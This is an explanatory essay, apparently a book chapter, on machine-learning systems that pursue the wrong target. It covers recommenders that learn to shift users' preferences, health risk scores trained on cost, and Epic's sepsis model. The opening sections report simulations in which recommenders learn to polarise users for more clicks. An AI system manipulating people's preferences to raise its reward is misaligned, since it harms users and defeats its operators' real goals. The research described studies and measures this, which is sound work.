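In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers algorithms that maximise the probability that a user clicks. He says the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*), rather than just to show people what they like to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so a click-maximiser could gain by making people more extreme.

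This is a special case of his wider argument, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that nobody can write a reward that includes and correctly weights everything people care about. A reward for clicks does not measure whether the user's tastes have changed.

Suppose a user with varied interests clicks on 20% of what a site recommends. Ten videos on a political scandal would turn her into an enthusiast who clicks on 40%, but she would click on only 5% of those ten. Over ten recommendations, the site would average 2 clicks from its usual mix and 0.5 from the scandal videos. Over a hundred, it would average 20 clicks if it kept to the usual mix and 36.5 if it showed the scandal videos first. Changing her interests therefore produces more reward only if the reward counts clicks over at least 18 recommendations.

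Russell's mechanism normally needs a reward that covers many steps. Recommendations must also change what people want in a direction that brings more reward, and the system must try the right sequence often enough to discover that it works. Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between an incentive that is present and one that a learning algorithm can find. A site could stand to gain for years from changing its users without its software ever learning to do so.

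### Simulated users

In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues described earlier, learners began to exploit their influence on later data when an outer loop selected among them. The researchers also built a toy news site where the recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Seeing a topic at the top of the site always increased a user's interest in it, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, predictions improved faster and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those with the outer loop also caused more change at the same accuracy. Usually the audience shrank to a single type of user, so a site can end up with predictable users by driving the others away, without changing anyone's interests.

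A program trained only on its immediate reward can still learn to act in ways that increase later rewards. Krueger and colleagues had a Q-learning program play a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. They set the discount factor to zero, so the program should have ignored the next round and never cooperated. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it received the point for having cooperated before, and it attributed that point to its current move.

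Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested a political version of Russell's claim in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point for every click. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers added a rule, based on studies of real social media users, that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own side.

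The recommender first showed left-wing users a mix of left-wing and centrist posts to identify their politics. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. It then returned to left-wing posts and got more clicks from these users, who had become more partisan. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and used both strategies on new users who were not in its training. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom its posts could not polarise.

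Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stayed with whatever had done best. This rule was nearly harmless and got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find it worrying that the recommender kept learning to manipulate users anyway. But the result also suggests that an operator in this situation could forbid the manipulation and lose few clicks.

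*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) used simulated users to compare a recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a short-sighted one that maximised only immediate engagement. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and users were designed to choose more predictably when their tastes lay near certain directions. The paper measured manipulation by how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

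| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it led users to choose had negative value when judged by their original tastes. Adding the other two measures to the reward largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would notice. The short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a change in users does not by itself show that a system has learned to change them for later gain.

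All these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how users would respond. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interest into their news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments show that ordinary learning methods can find and use a way to influence users when one exists, but they don't show how easily real people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice.

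### How far YouTube's design allows it

Some kinds of manipulation would be much harder to learn in the system Chen and colleagues describe than they were in the simulations. Its reward window of 4 to 10 hours covers an evening's viewing but not a change of outlook over several weeks. The system also trains only on recommendations that earned some immediate reward, and it leaves ignored videos out of its summary of the user, on the assumption that they had no effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender relied on posts that most users ignored, and YouTube's could learn to use such posts only from the few that people clicked.

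Learning to prepare a user for later recommendations is also hard, because the preparation raises the reward only if the right recommendations follow. The old recommenders chose what followed in the records, and the weight *π*/*β* corrects only for the recommendation being credited. Chen and colleagues left out corrections for later recommendations because multiplying many such ratios makes the estimates unstable. The system could still learn some of these strategies, since the old recommenders would often have followed up a user's new interest anyway. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends Chen's correction over several steps, which should make longer strategies easier to learn.

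Exploration is also limited. If a strategy began with ten unusual videos, each with a 1% chance of selection, the sequence would come up on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training could still learn the sequence piece by piece, but only if each piece brought some reward.

YouTube's staff may widen the window without meaning to. They run each live test for several days and look at watch time when they compare versions, so the comparison can act like the outer loop in Krueger's experiments. On this evidence, the system could plausibly learn to build up an interest over an evening through videos that people click on. A long plan that starts with videos people don't want would be much harder to learn.

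### What automated accounts can reveal

Most field research on YouTube has asked whether its recommendations lead viewers into "rabbit holes" of extreme or false content, and the answers conflict. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes the evidence from audits as mixed. Much of the difficulty is separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. If someone watches more and more extreme videos, YouTube may have led them to those videos, or they may have gone looking for them. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) notes that audits of real users' activity cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

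Researchers use "sock puppets", scripts that operate a browser as a person would, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains. A script might watch a fixed list of partisan videos to give its account a history, then follow the top recommendation twenty times while the researchers record what YouTube offers. Because the script follows the same rule throughout, a change in the viewer's wishes can't explain why its recommendations become more extreme, if they do.

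An audit's design affects its findings. Some earlier audits used accounts with no viewing history, on the assumption that personalisation made little difference. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* argues that this method probably underestimates the problem, because such accounts never set off the feedback between what someone watches and what YouTube recommends next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of whether YouTube favours colonial content, ran its scripts on machines in Kyrgyzstan with browsers set to Kyrgyz. It used each account only once, so that one run couldn't affect the next, and recorded home-page, search, autoplay and sidebar recommendations separately.

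One audit reviewed in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* found that an account could get out of a misinformation bubble by watching debunking videos. This suggests that the recommender follows an account's recent history, and it counts against the idea that YouTube keeps recommending videos that match a viewer's old interests regardless of what she watches next.

An audit that uses scripted accounts can show what the recommender offers to an account with a certain history, and it is a reason for concern if those offers become more extreme. But because a script has no preferences to change, the audit can't establish that the offers make anyone want extreme videos, which is what Russell's claim is about. It also can't easily distinguish a system that has learned to change people from a short-sighted one that gives too much weight to the last few clicks.

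Testing the claim would take an experiment on people. YouTube could randomly assign users to two versions of the recommender that differ only in how long a period the reward covers. After some months, it could show both groups the same varied selection of videos and measure how predictable their choices were. If the long-reward group's choices were more predictable, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim. The experiment on X found that an algorithmic feed can have lasting political effects, but it compared that feed with a chronological one, so it couldn't test the effect of a longer reward period.

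### Influence without a concept of a user

Russell describes the algorithms as not "particularly intelligent", and Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation illustrates why they don't need to be. Their recommender's only data on a user were six counts: how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts it had shown, and how many of each the user had clicked on. For each combination of counts, it stored an estimate of how many clicks would follow if it showed each type of post next.

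Suppose the counts indicate a left-wing user and the recommender happens to show a right-wing post, which the user ignores. The user then clicks left-wing posts more often, so Q-learning credits the right-wing post just as it would credit the shop's free sample. After many sessions, the recommender learns to show right-wing posts at that stage. It has no entry for opinions, anger or political parties. It would have learned the same policy if the researchers had relabelled the sources as jazz, folk and opera with the same click probabilities.

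The recommender's count of right-wing posts shown to a left-wing user indicates how far that user has been polarised, so in a narrow sense the recommender has learned what later clicks depend on. It could not detect polarisation that came from users talking to their neighbours, because its counts would not reflect those conversations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of tampering is close to the causal test, applied to one kind of effect. They compare the policy the recommender learned with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the recommender exploits its influence on users. Their simulated system does, and its behaviour with the centrist user also suggests this. The training process therefore counts as an agent under the causal test, with clicks as its goal and polarisation as a means. A copy of the recommender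 that had stopped learning would fail the test, because it would keep polarising left-wing users even if this no longer increased clicks, though Butlin would still call it an agent.

### The four questions

YouTube's staff set the recommender's goal by deciding which activities earn reward and for how many hours. The feedback loop extends further than on X because the videos a user watches become part of the state from which the system makes its next recommendation, and training credits a video for what happens afterwards.

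The system would adapt if its videos affected reward differently within the 4–10 hour window. During the live tests, YouTube trained the model continuously, on data less than a day old. If people began going to bed early because of long documentaries, the credit for documentaries would fall and the system would recommend fewer of them. So it passes the causal test for the reward YouTube wrote. It is unknown whether the system also adapts to its effects on what people want, and the published live tests didn't measure this.

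There is little evidence that YouTube's recommender represents what satisfaction is. As with X's model, training encourages it to learn why people watch only to the extent that their reasons affect what it is trained on, which here is the reward over the next few hours.

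## A health-care risk score that predicted cost in place of need

YouTube's recommender learns from what users do after each recommendation. Many American hospitals choose patients for extra care with a simpler model, which uses last year's records to forecast the coming year. The model is trained to predict a recorded outcome, called the training label, and a badly chosen label can defeat the purpose of the care programme.

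Companies that sell health-care risk models usually keep their workings secret. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one model's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' medical records, so they could compare what the model predicted with how ill people were. Hospitals and insurers use the model to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Models of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, give 70 million for this product alone.

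### Why the developers chose cost

Ideally, a hospital would give places to the patients whom the programme would help most. That would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Because this is hard, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and forecast need instead. The developers of this score used next year's total medical spending as their measure of need.

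The developers had sensible reasons to predict cost. Insurance claims record every patient's spending in the same unit, while health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and the programmes that use the scores exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar models.

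The model uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Because diagnoses depend on what doctors record, the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the gap in diabetes severity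 alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

The same scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Writing E for an average, the two findings are

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illnesses | score, Black] > E[illnesses | score, White].

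Both hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It spent $1,801 less a year when comparing patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when comparing patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic, time off work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower planned specialist and surgical costs but higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late.

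The paper concludes that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Black patients were considerably sicker on average than White patients, so selection by illness would have raised their share of those above the automatic threshold beyond 17.7%. A simple check by race could easily have missed this. An auditor might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, because their average score was slightly higher than White patients' and they made up only 11.9% of the sample.

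To estimate that share, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Two patients and one place

Suppose a hospital has one place left and two candidates. Mrs Hall has four chronic illnesses and gets all the treatment she needs, which will cost $12,000 next year. Mrs Reed has five chronic illnesses, and full treatment would cost $15,000. But her shifts clash with clinic hours, so she will miss appointments and her treatment will cost $11,000.

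| | Chronic illnesses | Cost of the care she needs | Actual cost next year | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hall | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Mrs Reed | 5 | $15,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The model's error is zero, so it has met its objective. The hospital sorts patients by score and gives the place to Mrs Hall, although Mrs Reed is sicker and has more trouble getting care. If the model had forecast $15,000 for Mrs Reed, the ranking would have been right for the programme, but training would have treated the forecast as a $4,000 error and lowered it. More data or a more powerful model would not help, because the forecasts are already correct.

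This could happen without anyone gaming the score, although such gaming is common in cases of Goodhart's law. The gap between cost and need was already in the claims before anyone used them to rank patients.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same training procedure and the same inputs, which excluded race, and differed only in the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the third of the data held out from training.

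| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other columns change much less, so a team that looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three labels.

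The rise to 26.7% is smaller than the rise to 46.5% in the simulated swap, but the swap used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to forecast them.

The score's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They hoped to build the change into a later version of the product. The 84% comes from a test on existing data, so it doesn't show how many more patients received help.

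A label based on illness can also understate need, for some of the same reasons that cost does. A patient who never sees a doctor, for example, has few recorded diagnoses. Using this label still assumes that the sickest patients benefit most, which was not tested with any of these models.

### Did the model misunderstand health?

One could say that the model failed because it treated low spending as a sign of good health, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) do in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. They write that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, and that preventing such failures takes models of the causes behind the data. Someone predicting need should work out how access to care affects cost, and how ethnicity affects access.

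That is good advice for whoever chooses the label, but it wouldn't have helped a model whose label was already fixed. A model that understood exactly why Mrs Reed misses her appointments would forecast $11,000 even more confidently, because the missed appointments really do lower her bill. Understanding the causes of cost would improve the model's cost forecasts, but the ranking would be just as unfair.

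The retraining experiment also counts against the idea that the model failed because it couldn't grasp health. Once the researchers made illness the label, an ordinary model could forecast illness better from the claims. The original model wasn't trained to do that. The more convincing explanation is that people specified the wrong target and the model predicted it well. The experiment shows that a lack of understanding wasn't why the places went to the wrong patients, but it doesn't show that the model understood health.

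Even an operator who cared only about saving money would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs would also have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

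Who should have noticed the bias is less clear. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in knowledge among the data scientists who built the score, the compliance staff who could have audited it and the clinicians who used it. It also describes the findings as limited to one medical centre, which understates their scope, because the score's maker reproduced the bias in national data.

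### A human analyst with the same instruction

Suppose the hospital had asked an analyst to list the 3% of patients who would cost the most next year. If she did the job well, her list would look much like the model's. Knowing medicine, and knowing that some patients have trouble getting to a clinic, would improve her forecasts. That knowledge would help Mrs Reed only if the analyst went beyond her instructions, asked what the list was for and told the hospital that it needed a different one.

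Cost remained the industry's standard label even though many people, unlike the model, could have raised that objection. They had reason to accept it, since the forecasts were accurate and the usual checks found little wrong. A human analyst working from the same reports might well have accepted it too.

The study also has some evidence on doctors, who understood illness and saw the scores. They received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and decided whether to consider them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance according to the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

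Enrolment also depended on things doctors didn't control, such as where a patient's practice was and whether her insurance had lapsed, so these figures don't measure medical judgement alone. They do suggest that having a knowledgeable person review the scores is a weak remedy for a bad label, whereas changing the label helped far more.

### Rules and audits since 2019

When the study came out, Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. US rules have since moved in two directions.

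In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule's ban on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists screening, risk assessment and eligibility tools among those covered, so the rule seems to cover a score like this one.

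As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The score in the study had no input for race. It did use age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, but reviewing those inputs would not have revealed that the label was the problem. To find that out, the hospital would have had to compare how ill Black and White patients were at the same score.

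Other rules required developers to disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied with certified health-record software. These disclosures, known as model cards, showed hospitals something of how a tool was designed and tested. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) dropped the requirement in a rule published on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The change takes effect on 28 December and also removes developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the model cards. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

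Few doctors may have opened the model cards, but a hospital's purchasing or compliance staff still need to know what a score predicts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that hospitals will rely more on contracts for what certification used to guarantee. The ban on discrimination still applies to hospitals, so they could remain responsible for a label that the certification rules no longer require the developer to disclose.

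Later research also gives reason to doubt that leaving race out makes a score fair. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared versions of a model with and without race. The model predicts patients' risk partly from family history, which the records understate more for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of participants it ranked as highest risk, compared with 74.4% when the model included race. The error came from an input, so changing the label would not have fixed it.

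### The four questions

The company that made the score determined what it would predict by choosing cost as the label. The hospital set the thresholds and adopted cost as its measure of need when it used the score to allocate places. Those choices led to the racial gap, whether or not the company or the hospital intended it.

A nurse's visits this year may change a patient's claims, which the model uses to score that patient next year. But only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled in the programme, so this feedback affects few people, and the training objective doesn't reward the model for what the programme achieves.

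The score would not adapt if its effects changed. If the extra care began to harm the patients with the highest scores, the same claims would still produce the same scores, and the hospital would keep enrolling those patients until somebody intervened. The maker did respond when outside researchers pointed out the bias, so people did the adapting, as they did at Facebook.

The model represents what predicts spending, and illness is a large part of that. The 3% of patients whom the retrained cost model ranked highest had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. But nothing in the training required the model to distinguish healthy patients from ill patients who go without care. Researchers could test whether it does by checking if its internal calculations separate patients with poor laboratory results from those with good results when their predicted costs are equal.

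## Hospital prediction models and what they rely on

The health-care risk score accurately predicted cost, which was the wrong quantity to predict. Hospitals also use models that predict outcomes they do need to know, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia or develop sepsis. These models can still mislead if their accuracy comes from signs of doctors' own decisions in the records. They may then be very accurate on past patients but fail when a doctor needs them.

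### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method in the project produced readable rules, including the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

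Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

A model trained on these records learns an average over the care that patients received:

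The probability that a patient with asthma dies is an average of the probability of death with intensive care and the probability of death with other care, weighted by the share of asthma patients who receive each. It therefore depends partly on how often these patients receive intensive care.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die in intensive care and 30% die without it, and that 90% of them get it. The model learns a risk of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 7.5%, which is below the 11% death rate among all patients in one of the project's datasets. This forecast is correct only while doctors keep giving 90% of asthmatics intensive care. If a hospital sends asthmatics home because of it, 30% of them will die.

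Unlike the cost score, the pneumonia model would have become inaccurate at predicting the outcome it was trained on once a hospital acted on its predictions. To stay accurate, it would have had to separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of the treatment asthmatics received.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient.

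The team knew how to correct the asthma error but decided against using the neural networks on patients because it couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find its weight on asthma and change it.

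Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that draws a separate risk curve for each fact about a patient, plus a few for pairs of facts, so that doctors can inspect and edit every part. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than that of uninterpretable methods. It had learned the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. It predicted lower risk, too, when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors seem to skip this test when a patient looks healthy, so the model was relying on their judgement rather than on a blood result.

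Hospitals never used the neural networks, so the harm to asthmatics remained hypothetical. They did use a sepsis model that may have relied on doctors' judgement in this way.

### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and that at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or are discharged to a hospice. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

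Epic Systems sells medical records software. Its chief executive has said the software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used logistic regression to turn a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert.

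*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Wong, Otles and colleagues also found that, at a threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those promptly. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

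Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model had served its purpose by finding 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The last point is fair, since a hospital might accept 38 alerts to save someone's life. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases.

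Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One researcher said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published results for the first version of Epic's model range from 0.47 to 0.83.

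### Counting only the early predictions

The figure of 0.47 comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well the score worked before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Their orders show roughly when this happened, because a doctor who suspects sepsis will order antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a test for lactate (which rises when organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

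The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
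| Before any order that suggests treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. In the last row, the score does no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the score depended on doctors' own judgment, partly because its inputs included antibiotics. An antibiotic prescription is a good sign of infection, but the doctor who wrote it already suspects one and doesn't need an alert.

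A less worrying explanation for part of the fall is that the record contains less information early in a stay. At the time of the first treatment order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, age and other background facts, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

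That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So more than half of the drop for Epic's model may have come from predicting earlier with less information, which would have lowered any model's performance. The rest is what we would expect if the score relied on doctors' suspicions. The evidence for this is decent, though it comes from one hospital system and a comparison with only one other model.

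### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a large collection of decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at all four.

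The second version also did much better on Kamran's test. When the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors' first relevant order, the range fell to 0.80–0.90. At Michigan, the new version fell from 0.82 to 0.80, whereas the old one had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 in Kamran's study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the levels are not strictly comparable. When the threshold was low enough to catch 60% of cases, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors acted.

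False alarms remain common. At that threshold, only 13–26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed in the next 12 hours. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers at Michigan left out 30% of the sepsis cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores, so alerts couldn't have affected what doctors ordered. The AUROC was 0.89 by the sepsis definition used in training, and it did not fall when the researchers kept only predictions from before the first blood culture or antibiotic.

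Performance fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, although their discussion says they found no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. The lactate result is hard to interpret because a measure of precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. That suggests the comparison was now among patients who were more likely to have sepsis and would be harder for any model to rank. Wong, Currey and colleagues found only a small fall before lactate orders, so the result from Dutta and colleagues alone is weak evidence that the new version copies doctors.

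The definition of sepsis raises a more serious doubt. Epic trained the new version using the Sepsis-3 definition, and both research teams used the same definition in their evaluations. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to medical records, they count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected therefore counts as not having it. A model could do well on this label by predicting which patients doctors will suspect. Predicting this a few hours early would still be useful, but these studies can't show whether the model finds patients whose sepsis doctors miss.

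The label may also put the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In Dutta's study, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. A warning that comes before the labelled onset may therefore still come after a good doctor would have started treatment, though eight cases are too few to compare the two figures closely.

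Researchers are now building sepsis models that use language models to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes. Dutta and colleagues expect that this could improve predictions, and give "the suspicion of infection" as an example of what the notes contain. But it could also repeat the earlier fault, because a model that extracts a doctor's suspicion from her notes can predict sepsis very well without adding to what she already knows. Kamran's test will therefore be even more important for these models than it was for Epic's first version.

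### When the clue and the disease come apart

Kamran's test separates an illness from the doctors' response to it, which usually occur together. Radiology researchers had earlier separated disease from other clues by testing models at new hospitals. They were looking for shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere.

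Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The network trained on both sets reached 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.82 on images from Indiana.

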